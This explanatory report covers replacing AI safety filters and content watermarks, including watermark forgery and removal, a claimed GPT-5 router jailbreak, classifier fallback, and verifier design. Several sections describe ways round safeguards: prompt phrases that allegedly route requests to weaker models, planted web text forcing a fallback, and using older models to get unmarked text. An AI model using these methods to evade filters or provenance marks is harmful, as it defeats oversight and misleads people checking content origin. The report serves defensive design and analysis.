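In a text watermark, the key and a window of preceding words together determine which next words are "green". The size of that window affects both forgery and removal. A short window gives a forger fewer combinations to learn, and forgers have imitated one short-window scheme for less than $50. With a long window, a small edit is more likely to change the words the detector relies on.

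Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) measured this trade-off in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*. As the window grew, forgery became much less successful, but the detector also found fewer of the marked texts after ChatGPT had reworded them (middle column, at a false positive rate of 1%).

| Window size in tokens | Reworded texts detected, standard scheme | Reworded texts detected, with only 16 hash values |
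|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5% | 80.3% |
| 8 | 49.5% | 78.9% |
| 16 | 43.1% | 72.9% |
| 32 | 32.4% | 53.4% |

If a provider moved from a window of four to a window of eight to deter forgers, it would detect about a third fewer reworded texts. During the overlap, someone trying to remove the mark would prefer to start with text from the new version, while a forger would imitate the old one.

The last column of the table shows a way to soften the trade-off. The scheme gives each word in the window a number, called a hash value, and the smallest number decides which next words are green. With tens of thousands of possible numbers, usually only one word has the smallest, and changing that word destroys the signal at that point. With only 16 possible numbers, two or more words often share the smallest, and the signal survives if any one of them remains. By a formula from Shen and colleagues, an attacker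 would then have to erase an average of 1.6 words instead of one to destroy the signal at a given point in a 16-word window. The smaller range of numbers did not make forgery easier in their tests.

Using only 16 hash values made the text worse, because it allows only 16 lists of green words. SEEK, the full scheme from Shen and colleagues, divides the vocabulary into groups and chooses the green words in each group separately. With 16 groups, this allows up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists. Shen and colleagues report that, compared with a standard scheme with a window of four, SEEK improves resistance to forgery by 82–92% and resistance to removal by 6–25%, depending on the texts. The forgery results are for attackers who learn the watermark from statistics of marked text.

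An attacker can forge watermarked text by editing a genuine answer, without learning the watermark. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change a few words in marked sentences to make them false. The detector still reported the watermark in 94% of the results, and in a sample of 100 that the researchers read, 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. A watermark that survives more editing makes this kind of forgery easier. A new key doesn't prevent it, because the mark in the edited text comes from the provider.

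## What deployed AI services show

Evidence from deployed services is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments because outsiders rarely know which model or filter handled a request. Most accounts come from companies describing their own products or from security firms that sell testing.

### The claim about GPT-5's router

The GPT-5 that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 was a group of models behind a router, though many users assumed it was a single model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists the variants that OpenAI documented: a main model, a "thinking" model for harder problems, a smaller version of each, and a "thinking-pro" version. On 19 August, the security firm Adversa AI announced that simple phrases in a prompt could make the router choose a weaker model, so that old jailbreaks worked again.

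According to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*, the firm's researchers reached this conclusion while measuring how GPT-5 refuses requests. Some prompts produced inconsistent replies that they could not explain, and they suspected that different models were answering. They then found that some old jailbreaks worked again, and that mentioning an older model in the prompt could let a jailbreak succeed where GPT-5 alone would have refused.

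The researchers inferred a change of model from a change in the replies, but other causes could produce the same change. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a jailbreak that works on 10% of attempts against a single model has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Adding a reference to another model also changes the prompt, which could affect the answer even if the same model gives it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested another cause of inconsistency to Goldman. He believes the router sometimes sends parts of one query to different models and combines answers that contradict each other, though he could not confirm this.

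A controlled test could show whether a phrase helps a jailbreak succeed. If the phrase raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a tester would need about 200 attempts with it and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To show that the router is responsible, the tester would also need a record of which model answered each time.

SecurityWeek's statement that an answer might come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o fits poorly with OpenAI's documentation, since neither model is among the variants that Goldman lists. It is more plausible that a prompt can push a request towards one of the smaller GPT-5 variants, because researchers have manipulated open-source routers in this way. This would matter for safety only if the smaller variants were easier to jailbreak.

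SecurityWeek's article contains no reply from OpenAI and no independent test. Goldman reported that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, but her article was about complaints over the quality of answers and appeared on 12 August, a week before the firm's announcement. OpenAI's statement therefore neither confirms nor denies what the firm announced.

The claim also assumes that an older model has weaker protection, which may not be true. UNU's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*, a United Nations University summary of tests by two security firms, reports that with prompts hardened against attack, GPT-4o scored 97% for safety and GPT-5 only 55%. If the same held inside ChatGPT, a jailbreak would have been less likely to work on a request sent to GPT-4o than on one sent to GPT-5. The scores come from the weeks after GPT-5's release and depend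 on the testers' choice of attacks and hardened prompts, so they don't prove that GPT-4o was safer in ordinary use.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports routing in the opposite direction, with prompts meant for GPT-5 going to an undocumented safety variant instead. The evidence is weak because the author is pseudonymous, published the analysis independently, and used another language model to process the data. A router that sends risky requests to a more careful model would be a safeguard, and an attacker would try to avoid the switch rather than cause it.

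### Older models that stay in service

An attacker does not need to fool a router if the service lets users choose the model, as most of OpenAI's competitors did at the time, according to SecurityWeek. Companies also have reasons besides software migration to keep old models. When GPT-5 replaced earlier models in ChatGPT, users complained that they had lost models they treated as friends, therapists or romantic partners, and OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for some paying customers.

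Several of the experts Goldman interviewed expect old and new models to keep running side by side. According to You, a company can recover more of what it spent on training an older model by still using it for questions whose answers haven't changed. Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale adds that a company with several models can upgrade one without disrupting the rest. OpenAI has said it hopes to merge its models into one. Until a company merges its models, it may also upgrade its safeguards one model at a time.

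Anthropic can keep an older model available for months alongside newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the company's flagship in February 2026. According to Dubach (2026), it was still available as a "legacy" model on 7 November, although Anthropic by then recommended newer models for most work, and it was not due to be retired before 5 February 2027.

Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request: Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a classifier declines a request, the developer can often have another Claude model answer it, according to the same page.

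Sending blocked requests to another model, as Anthropic recommends, isn't necessarily a downgrade, because a model missing from the list of six may still have a filter. Anthropic tested the final version of its two-stage filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which isn't on the list. The models also differ in capability, and Anthropic's case for sending the requests elsewhere depends on that difference.

### Fallback from Claude Fable to Opus

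Anthropic recommends its Fable models for the most demanding work. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 in the Claude apps, an Opus model normally answers it in the same conversation. Anthropic sends blocked requests about biology, chemistry and the life sciences to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The filters also cover a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, such as designing chips to run them. Anthropic describes these filters as intentionally broad.

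Anthropic makes this switch because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, as the company explained when it improved the model's biology safeguards. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design can serve either medicine or weapons, so Anthropic sends them to Opus 5. The danger of an answer depends on how much the model can contribute as well as how often its filter fails, so the less capable model is meant to be the safer one here.

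Under the adapted definition of a downgrade given earlier, an attacker who triggers the fallback has not carried out a downgrade attack, because the policy itself prescribes the second model. The attacker also gains nothing from the switch, since they could have chosen the Opus model from the start. The risk depends on how dangerous that model is with its own safeguards. Biology requests go to Opus 5, which is listed among the models whose classifiers can decline requests, so they may fail a second time. Opus 4.8, which receives the hacking requests, isn't listed there, although it may have other protection.

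Switching to a less capable model works best when the harmful part of a task needs rare expertise. It offers little protection against content that any model can write, such as a threatening letter. An attacker might also get Fable to help with the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project and leave the rest to Opus. Anthropic's checks make this harder because they cover everything the model reads, including its memory and any files, so they may connect a new request with earlier material.

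Anthropic also has to reassess capability whenever it changes the fallback model. Its June 2026 billing guide describes an automatic fallback for developers that worked only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected to add other combinations. Biology requests in the Claude apps now go to Opus 5, a newer model. If a company kept upgrading its fallback model, that model could eventually become capable enough to need the same restrictions as the first model.

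The checks also cover web search results and material from connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. An attacker could plant such text on a web page and force a fallback to a less capable model for anyone whose Claude model reads it, much as the POODLE attacker made connections fail until a browser used an older protocol. If the less capable model were also easier to manipulate through planted text, the attacker could then exploit that. This attack is hypothetical, and the fallback was designed for requests that are themselves suspicious.

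Users can prevent the automatic switch. Opus 5 and 5.5 have a similar fallback, and Anthropic describes a setting for them that pauses the conversation after a block so that the user can edit the message or manually send it to a less capable model. Developers have a similar choice. In the version Anthropic described in June, a developer had to name the fallback model in the request, and an annotation in the response showed any switch. Without a named fallback model, the developer received a refusal that identified the classifier responsible.

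### Whether users should see the switch

Anthropic did not always tell users when a safeguard affected an answer. On 11 June 2026, it announced that requests flagged under its restrictions on language model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and hacking requests already did. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the change also covered suspected distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

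If a service shows users when it switches models, they can distinguish a poor answer by Fable from an answer by another model. Showing the switch would also have made the claim about GPT-5's router much easier to check. But it also lets attackers see at once which wordings the filter catches and keep adjusting a request until no switch occurs.

Anthropic partly offsets this by charging for requests that its biology, distillation or language model development classifiers block before the model has written anything. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge alone probably has little effect. If blocked requests are billed at the $4 per million input tokens that Dubach gives for Opus 5.5, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $40. Closing accounts after a few refusals would hinder a persistent attacker more.

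The documentation describes how the fallback is meant to work, but not how often the second model still gives useful answers to dangerous requests. Without that figure, it is not possible to judge whether the fallback reduces harm.

### How Google tries to limit the number of watermark versions

Google had used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Gowal and colleagues expect that detectors will eventually check most content shared on the web, for example on social media and in search engines, and that they may run orders of magnitude more often than encoders. At that scale, even a few more watermark versions are expensive to run if each needs its own detector.

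SynthID-Image therefore adds its watermark to the finished picture, so one encoder can serve many generators. Some other methods build the watermark into the generator, and a company using them may need a new detector whenever it changes the generator. SynthID-Image's watermark can also carry a payload, a hidden message that distinguishes between models or customers. When Google releases a new image generator, it can change the payload and keep the watermark. It needs a new watermark version only when it changes the encoder.

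If a watermark encoder's marks are too similar from one picture to the next, outsiders may be able to extract the pattern from published images. Gowal and colleagues note that this is difficult to correct after release, so they give more weight to threats that the encoder can address. A better encoder would protect new images but not the old mark.

Gowal and colleagues warn that versions may "inherit" vulnerabilities but don't explain how. One likely route is the transfer of attacks between similar models, which they discuss elsewhere. An attacker builds a local substitute for a detector, finds alterations that fool the substitute, and tries them on the real detector. If a company trains its new watermark much as it trained the old one, an attack prepared against the old version is more likely to work on the new one.

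Attacks can also carry over between two watermarks of the same age. Google uses one variant of its SynthID watermark in its own services and offers another, SynthID-O, to partners. The more widely a company distributes one variant, the more material attackers have for preparing attacks on the others. Gowal and colleagues raise this concern about publicly released models in particular. Giving each variant its own key would not remove the risk if the weakness lay in how the detectors process images.

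Gowal and colleagues propose a defence against forgery that checks each image against stored fingerprints as well as for the watermark. This defence weakens over time. They expect to keep fingerprints only for a limited period, because storage costs money and false matches become more common as the database grows. A company is most likely to have deleted the fingerprints of images with the oldest mark. Once those fingerprints are gone, the verifier must either reject genuine old images or accept the mark without the second check.

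Checking images in stages to save computation could also make watermarks easier to remove. Gowal and colleagues mention running fast, less robust detectors first and slower, more robust ones afterwards. If the fast detector can decide on its own that an image is unmarked, an attacker only has to damage the watermark enough to fool that detector. Letting the fast detector only confirm watermarks and pass every other image on avoids this problem, but it saves little computation when most images are unmarked.

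SynthID's developers foresee these risks but do not report an attack through an old version. Their account is still useful evidence because they run one of the largest watermarking systems and have no commercial reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

### The EU's marking rules and the transition for older models

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new models, but companies had until 2 December to make older ones comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. For four months, a company could therefore legally offer marked new models alongside unmarked old ones.

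About 190 signatories, including Anthropic, have signed a Code of Practice that accompanies the rules. Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text, a text watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Two companies can use the same watermarking method but can't detect each other's watermarks, because each has its own key. Anthropic's detector can't identify text from another company's model. Someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text must therefore check with each provider separately, and the chance of a false match grows with each detector used, as it does with each version checked.

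For files such as images, Anthropic also uses Content Credentials, which are signed notes in a file's metadata that follow an industry standard called C2PA. Any software that supports the standard can read them, so they are easier to share between companies than a watermark. But they are also easier to lose, because a screenshot or a change of file format can remove them. Text copied out of a chat carries only the watermark.

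The Code also affects who can use the detectors. When Anthropic explained its watermark in August, its detection service was not yet available. By 10 November, Anthropic was offering the service as a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups. It described this access as part of its commitments under the Code. Some businesses could also use the service to check their own Claude output. Limited access makes it harder for forgers to test their work, but also means few outsiders can check how well the watermark works.

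The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the watermark is designed to meet Anthropic's legal duty as a model provider, while businesses that publish the output may have disclosure duties of their own. A business that stays with an older model therefore relies on Anthropic for the watermark, but still has to work out what the law requires of its own product.

### Claude's older models before and after the deadline

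Two versions of Anthropic's help page, from 10 November and 3 December 2026, show how the rollout went for models that lacked a complete watermark in November.

| Models | Text watermark on 10 November | Text watermark on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the rollout on Amazon Bedrock due to finish that day | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, but unreliable with some settings; Bedrock rollout due to finish that day | Yes, but unreliable with some settings |
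| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Apparently none | Yes, but unreliable with some settings |
| Opus 3 | Not listed | Apparently only on Anthropic's own platforms, and unreliable with some settings |

In November, the four models in the third row seem to have had Content Credentials for files but no watermark in their text. So some Claude models were apparently still producing unmarked text 100 days after the duty took effect, which the law allowed. By 3 December, the day after the transition ended, Anthropic reported some form of text watermark for all 19 models on its list.

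But every model that gained a text watermark between the two dates came with a warning that the mark may be unreliable if the user changes certain settings. The number of models with this warning rose from one to six. Anthropic's table doesn't list the cause, but a setting that makes the model nearly always choose the most likely next word would leave little room for a mark.

A user who wants unmarked text can therefore still choose an older model with unusual settings. For Opus 4.6, this could remain possible until at least 5 February 2027, 65 days after the deadline, unless Anthropic improves the watermark or withdraws the model sooner. Users can't turn off the watermark in models launched since August, as Barnes & Thornburg says, but some users can weaken it in the older models. Those models are less capable, but that may matter little for a short article or a batch of fake reviews.

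Watermark coverage can also depend on where the user is. Anthropic applied the mark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region, and it is still considering other approaches. If it later marked text only in Europe, users elsewhere would get unmarked text, and some European users might get it too by appearing to connect from another country.

If Anthropic's detector finds no match in a text from October 2026, Opus 4.6 may still have written it. The text's date would help a verifier interpret that result, but only if the date comes from a reliable source.

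The help page gives Anthropic's own account of the watermark's coverage but includes no measurement of how much text carries a detectable mark. The rollout put marked models alongside unmarked ones, not two versions of a watermark, so it provides no evidence of how often forgers would succeed by imitating an old mark after Anthropic introduced a new one.

Even if Anthropic watermarked text from all its models, users could still go to another company. According to Axios, OpenAI's watermarking efforts in August still focused mainly on images and audio rather than text, so someone trying to avoid a text watermark could have switched providers instead of looking for an older Claude model.

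## How to design a verifier for the migration

Nobody appears to have published a complete procedure for replacing a safety filter or a watermark while the old version is still in use. The two procedures below therefore draw on proofs, experiments and practice in related fields, so some of their rules are better supported than others. In the tables, "inference" marks anything that is based on related evidence and seems not to have been tested.

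### Replacing a safety filter

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List every route to the model | Practice in network security, where forgotten servers exposed modern ones |
| 2. Let the server choose the filter, never the requester | Proof, if the requester can't influence the facts the server uses |
| 3. Run the new filter on live traffic without letting it decide | Practice at Uber and Cisco |
| 4. Require the new filter on every route, and let the old one only add refusals | Proof |
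| 5. Refuse the request if the new filter fails to answer | Attacks on browsers that retried with older protocols; inference for filters |
| 6. Record which versions judged each request | Practice with signing keys; inference for filters |
| 7. Set a retirement date for the old filter | Practice with older models; the criteria below are inference |

The list of routes should start from the machines that run the model and work outwards to the products that call them. A list that starts from the products can miss a forgotten batch service or partner platform, and an attacker needs only one missed route. For each route, the provider records which filter checks it, who can change that filter, and whether anything the requester sends affects which filter is used. Older models and fallback models need their own entries.

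The version name in a request may still select the model, but it must not select the filter. A moderation service that lets customers choose the filter by name has to restrict them to an approved list.

The check's place in the system also matters. Hybrid key exchange loses its protection against downgrades outside a protocol such as TLS, so Gupta and Rana built that protection into the key itself. A filter inside a company's chat app has the same weakness, because the company's next product may call the model directly.

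It is safer to enforce the requirement at the last step, when the server releases the model's answer. The filter could attach a MAC to each approval, computed over the request, the answer, the filter's version number and the time. The server would release an answer only if it had a recent approval from the current version. A route that skipped the new filter would then return no answers, and its users would soon report the problem. Nobody could reuse the approval of a harmless request for a harmful one, because the MAC would not match. If answers appear word by word, the filter would have to approve each portion. This design is analogous to the bound combiner, but the proof for key exchange does not extend to it.

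### From shadow mode to enforcement

While the new filter runs in shadow mode, the company can measure how many harmless requests the filter would refuse. To measure a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, it needs a sample of roughly 76,000 requests. Reviewers only have to read the requests the new filter would have refused, about 380 harmless ones plus any harmful ones.

Requests that only one of the two filters would refuse should be counted separately. Dropping the old filter would let through the harmful requests that only it catches, but also the harmless ones that only it refuses.

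The usual next step is to enforce the new filter for a small share of accounts and then for more, but someone with many accounts can look for one that still has only the old filter. The company can instead turn the new filter on for every account at once, with a threshold so lenient that it refuses only the clearest cases, and tighten the threshold over the following days. Every account then faces the same checks, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more.

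The old filter stays at full strength during this period, and a request must pass both filters. Anything the old filter blocks therefore stays blocked at every stage, and tightening the new filter can only reduce what gets through. If the new filter blocks too much legitimate traffic, engineers can loosen it without reducing protection below its level before the migration. This argument assumes that the old filter still works on the model in use. If the model changes too, the old filter may need a new threshold or retraining.

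### Refusals, outages and computing cost

Requiring requests to pass both filters increases the number of harmless requests refused. Once the new filter is at full strictness, the company can limit this increase by loosening the old one so that it refuses only the highest-scoring requests. If the new filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and the old one 0.1%, together they wrongly refuse at most 0.6%.

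Refusing requests whenever the new filter fails also makes the service less available. If the filter is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a service with ten million requests a day refuses about 10,000 of them on average. A second copy of the same version can handle most of these, but the old filter should not handle them alone, because that would recreate the weakness behind POODLE. An attacker may still cause timeouts to disrupt the service for others, so a request that overloads the filter should fail without delaying other requests.

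The amount of computation is sometimes the better objection to running both filters. Running both Anthropic's previous filter and its final system on every request would take about thirty times as much computation as running the final system alone. A company in that position could use the old filter only on subjects where shadow mode showed that it still catches something, and have the server decide which requests those are. It should not run the old filter on a random sample of requests, because an attacker could retry until a request was not sampled.

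### Retiring the old filter

An old filter is a security risk on any route where it still decides alone, but not where it can only add refusals to the new filter's. The company therefore needs one date by which the old filter stops deciding alone on every route, and another by which it is removed.

After the earlier date, the old filter can no longer approve anything by itself. This date should be firm, and any route that has not adopted the new filter by then should lose access to the model. Customers may need months of notice before a model is withdrawn, but they rarely need it for a filter change, because their software does not refer to the filter by name.

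The later date, when the old filter stops running, can depend on results. If reviewers confirm 3,000 harmful requests and find none that only the old filter would have stopped, the company can be 95% confident that the old filter alone would stop less than 0.1% of similar requests. Attackers will change their requests, though, so human testers should also attack the new filter by itself before the old one is turned off.

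The log for each decision should contain the route, the model, and each filter's version, thresholds and verdict. If someone later discovers a gap in the old filter, the company can find the requests that the old filter approved alone and, if it kept their text, run the new filter on them.

### Replacing a watermark

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Give each version its own key | Experiments on encryption systems that shared keys |
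| 2. Start the new detector before the new encoder, and stop the old encoder before the old detector | Practice with signing keys; Google's plans for SynthID |
| 3. Report which version matched, with its present status | Proof that status needs an updated record; the format is inference |
| 4. Divide the false positive limit among the detectors | Proof |
| 5. Give an old match less weight once someone can forge that version | Proof that the file alone can't settle the matter; the weights are inference |
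| 6. Retire the old detector one use at a time | Inference |

The company should draw each new key at random. For text, *TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026) instead proposes using a one-way function to turn each key into the next, so that nobody can work back from today's key to last month's. A regulator supervises the secure hardware that holds the keys. The design is meant to stop a provider from backdating text in a copyright dispute. In a plain chain of this kind, however, anyone who obtained an old key could compute all the later ones, so the chain would not protect a company that is changing its key because the old one leaked.

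If the new encoder starts before its detector is ready, the verifier will report new files as unmarked. The old encoder should stop soon after the new one starts, because access to output under several keys at once can help people remove the marks. The company should also record the last day the old encoder ran on each platform, including partners' platforms.

If the verifier answers only "yes", users can't tell a current mark from one that outsiders have learned to copy. Reporting the version may help forgers see which one they have imitated, but forgers can also learn from a yes-or-no answer whether they have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second, which makes both kinds of answer less useful for trial and error.

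The company should state one false positive rate for the whole verifier. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* recommends reporting the rate both for a single key and for the number of keys in use.

### Keeping a record of each version's status

A watermark's meaning can change after publication. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for publishers who correct an image and reissue it. Copies of the earlier image stay in circulation with valid watermarks, and a verifier has to determine whether a copy is current, superseded, an edit the publisher never issued, or impossible to classify.

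Their central argument is that the verifier needs a trusted record that the publisher can update. If everything the verifier relies on (the image, the key and any reference data) stays as it was on the day of issue, its inputs are identical before and after the correction. It must then give the same answer both times, and one of those answers is wrong. To show which of *n* issues is current, or that none is, the record needs at least ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ bits, which is four bits for twelve issues.

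Li and colleagues followed 480 images through four issues each. Their system correctly classified issued images as current or superseded in 99.67% of 4,800 queries. Much of this accuracy comes from the record rather than their watermark. When they added the same kind of record to four existing watermarks that carry one message for the whole image, accuracy was 94.7% to 100%. Each query gave the verifier the key and the identity of the image's family, so these figures don't measure how well it would classify a file of unknown origin.

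A company with several watermark versions can keep a similar list, with one entry for each version. Each entry records the dates when the encoder ran and whether anyone is known to have forged the mark. The company should sign the list and give it an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker could carry out a downgrade by blocking updates, which would keep a partner's verifier on a list from before the forgery.

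### The verifier in pseudocode

In the pseudocode, `p0[v]` and `p1[v]` are the two calibrated p-values for version `v`. A small `p0` is evidence that the mark is present, and a small `p1` is evidence that it is absent. The limits `a[v]` add up to the total false positive rate the company accepts, and `b` is the limit on wrongly clearing a marked file.

```
verify(file):
    status = signed list of versions and their present status
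    if status is missing or expired: return ABSTAIN

    for each version v in service:
        run detector v on file
        if the detector fails:               result[v] = unsure
        else if p0[v] <= a[v] and p1[v] > b: result[v] = match
        else if p1[v] <= b and p0[v] > a[v]: result[v] = clear
        else:                                result[v] = unsure

    M = all versions whose result is match
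    E = trusted date, provider record or fingerprint, if any

    if M holds versions that no encoder applies together:
        return CONFLICT, with M and E
    if E contradicts a version in M:
        return CONFLICT, with M and E
    if M contains the newest version:
        return NEW MATCH
    if M is not empty and result[newest] is clear:
        return OLD MATCH ONLY, with version, status and E
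    if every result is clear:
        return NO MATCH
    return ABSTAIN
```

An unmarked file can produce a new match, an old match or a conflict only if at least one detector wrongly finds a match. By the union bound, the combined probability of these three outcomes is therefore below the company's total limit. A marked file receives "no match" with probability at most *b*. Neither guarantee covers forgery or deliberate removal, which is true of calibration in general.

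The loop runs every detector even after one finds a match. A verifier that stopped at the first match would use less computation but would never detect a conflict.

A conflict is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove forgery. It can arise innocently when a user uploads an old marked picture and asks the new model to change it. The result carries the new mark and may keep traces of the old one. Li and colleagues ran marked images through four AI editors. With four existing watermarks, roughly 30% to 39% of the edited pictures still carried the original message. Adding a new mark might erase more of these traces, depending on how compatible the two methods are.

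The verifier also needs to be able to abstain, and to tell users explicitly when it does. When Li and colleagues brightened their images by 15%, the system recognised the current issue only 72.5% of the time. But its errors on issued images were to call them unissued edits or to abstain, and it did not mistake superseded images for current ones. A verifier that had to answer yes or no would confidently misjudge many such images.

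### A picture that appears after its encoder has gone

Suppose a company starts its new encoder on 1 March and stops the old one on 31 March. On 20 May, researchers publish a way to forge the old mark. On 10 June, a picture of a burning chemical plant appears on a social network, with metadata dated 14 February. The old detector finds a match and the new one doesn't, so the outcome is "old match only".

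The picture may be genuine, because people often post images months after making them. A forger may have added the mark in June, or a partner may have kept using the old encoder in April without telling the company. The match may also be an accident.

A verifier needs evidence from outside the file to separate the first two explanations reliably, because a good forgery can have the same detector scores as a genuine image. The argument from Li and colleagues applies here too. An old match was strong evidence on 19 May that the company's model had made the picture, but much weaker evidence on 21 May, although the file, the key and the detector had not changed.

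| Additional evidence | Outcome | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the date in the metadata | Old match only | Unsettled, because the uploader can edit that date |
| A web archive held the same picture on 3 March | Old match only, with a trusted date | Probably genuine |
| The company stored a matching fingerprint on 14 February | Old match only, with a fingerprint | The company's model made this picture or a close original |
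| The company has every fingerprint from the old encoder's lifetime, and none matches | Conflict | Probably forged or heavily altered |
| The company has deleted its fingerprints from February | Old match only | Unsettled |
| The picture shows a newspaper front page from 9 June | Conflict | The retired encoder did not mark this picture in its present form |

The trusted date has to fall before 20 May, when forgery became possible. A late date proves little by itself. It matters less whether the date also falls before 31 March, but earlier is still better because someone may have found the method privately before the researchers published it.

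Che and colleagues object that an ordinary timestamp shows when somebody registered a file, not when the model generated it. This is a serious defect in a dispute over who wrote a text first, but for the picture, the timestamp only needs to show that the file existed before forgers could have made it.

The company could also write the date into the watermark. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries a 136-bit payload, and 16 bits could number every day for 179 years. But a forger who can imitate both the mark and its payload can write any date, so this would not count as a trusted date. It would help only if forging the payload were much harder than forging the mark.

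Provider records can include the time of generation, the account and the encoder version. They are the most direct evidence, but they require the company to keep information about its users. Fingerprints contain less information and are useful here because they fail differently from watermarks. Gowal and colleagues note that similarity search tends to produce false matches, whereas watermark detection tends to miss watermarked content. A fingerprint match doesn't rule out a small but important change to the content, and a missing match means nothing if the company kept records for only some of its platforms.

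### How much weight an old match deserves

Even without forgers, a match is less convincing when genuine marked files are rarer. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* gives an example with one million documents, 0.1% of them watermarked. A detector that finds 90% of the watermarked ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1% reports about 900 true matches and 999 false ones, so only 47.4% of its matches are correct.

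After a company retires an encoder, the share of newly posted images that carry a genuine old mark will probably fall. Suppose one million images appear in the first month and 1,000 of them carry the old mark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked images and has a false positive rate of 0.01% flags 900 correctly and about 100 by mistake, so 90% of its matches are correct. If forgers add 500 images and 60% of them pass, the share of correct matches drops to 69%. If only 100 images with genuine old marks appear in a month one year later, and the number of forgeries stays the same, that share drops to about 18%.

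A fingerprint check can recover much of the lost certainty. If it recognises 95% of genuine images and wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, then in the month with 69% correct matches, about 855 images would pass both checks, and nearly all of them would be genuine. Another 445 would pass only the watermark check. Calling all of these forgeries would mislabel about 45 genuine images, or 10% of the group.

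How certain a match must be depends on what people do with it. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* distinguishes an internal flag, a public label, an enforcement action and a legal attribution, each with its own standard of evidence. If a correct attribution has value *V* and a wrong one does harm *H*, it is worth acting on a match only when the probability that it is correct exceeds

*H* / (*V* + *H*).

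If accepting a forgery does five times as much harm as accepting a genuine mark does good, accepting a match is worthwhile only when the mark is at least 83% likely to be genuine. A match with the old version meets this threshold in the first month, when there are no forgers, but falls below it once they arrive.

This lets the company retire the old detector in stages. It first stops using a match from the old detector alone as evidence against anyone, then stops putting public labels on files that have only such a match. The detector can still provide leads to people who have other evidence. The company should shut it down when it rarely adds a correct answer, or when giving its share of the false positive limit to a newer version would help users more.

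### What hybrid signatures suggest about marking twice

Digital signatures, like encryption, are moving to quantum-safe algorithms. By 2023, however, published attacks had broken 48% of the proposals from the first round of the US standards competition. Some designers therefore sign each message with both an old and a new algorithm, a combination called a hybrid signature. Bindel, Hale and colleagues (2026) describe the options in *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, a document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

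A verifier that accepts either signature alone is open to two attacks. In a stripping attack, the adversary takes a message with both signatures, removes one, and gives the rest to a verifier that checks only the other. The remaining signature is genuine because the signer did produce it. In a component forgery, the adversary breaks one algorithm and signs a new message with it, which works if verifiers accept that algorithm's key on its own.

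The simplest hybrid places the two signatures side by side:

- *σ*₁ = Sign₁(*ℓ* ‖ *m*)
- *σ*₂ = Sign₂(*ℓ* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the message and *ℓ* is a label that marks the signature as hybrid. An attacker can discard *σ*₂ and present *ℓ* ‖ *m* as an ordinary message with the signature *σ*₁, and a verifier for the first algorithm will accept it. Anyone who checks the message can still see the label, so Bindel and colleagues call this weak non-separability. But an attacker who can also forge the first signature can remove the label.

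Strong non-separability means neither signature verifies without the other. This requires fusing the two algorithms and rules out backwards compatibility, because an old verifier can no longer check the old signature by itself. An old verifier that skips the new signature depends entirely on the security of the old signature.

The same conflict arises when a company puts both watermarks in everything it makes during a changeover. Requiring both marks provides the main benefit of a hybrid, since a forger must imitate both, and the old mark gives some protection if the new one has an undiscovered flaw. But the verifier must then reject older images, which have only the old mark. If it accepts the old mark alone, a forger only has to imitate that one.

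The company could announce that everything it generates from a certain day on carries both marks. This would work like a label that an attacker can't remove, because it is outside the file. It helps only when the verifier has a trusted date for the file's creation, because otherwise a forger can claim that the file is older.

Ordinary editing often damages watermarks, whereas resizing a picture doesn't affect the signature on a saved original. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that someone stripped it. If each mark survives everyday handling 95% of the time and the losses are independent, both survive in only about 90% of genuine files. There also seems to be no watermark with strong non-separability, which would require the old mark to become undetectable whenever the new one was lost. That would make both marks easier to remove.

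Bindel and colleagues also warn that strict checking by the intended recipient doesn't protect other systems that accept the same key. If a social network still runs a copy of the old detector and treats every match as proof, careful rules at the company's own service won't help the network's users. The company has to update or withdraw those copies, or require them to check the status list. Separate keys for single and double marking would reduce the problem, but somebody may fail to follow a ban on reusing keys, as Bindel and colleagues say of signatures.

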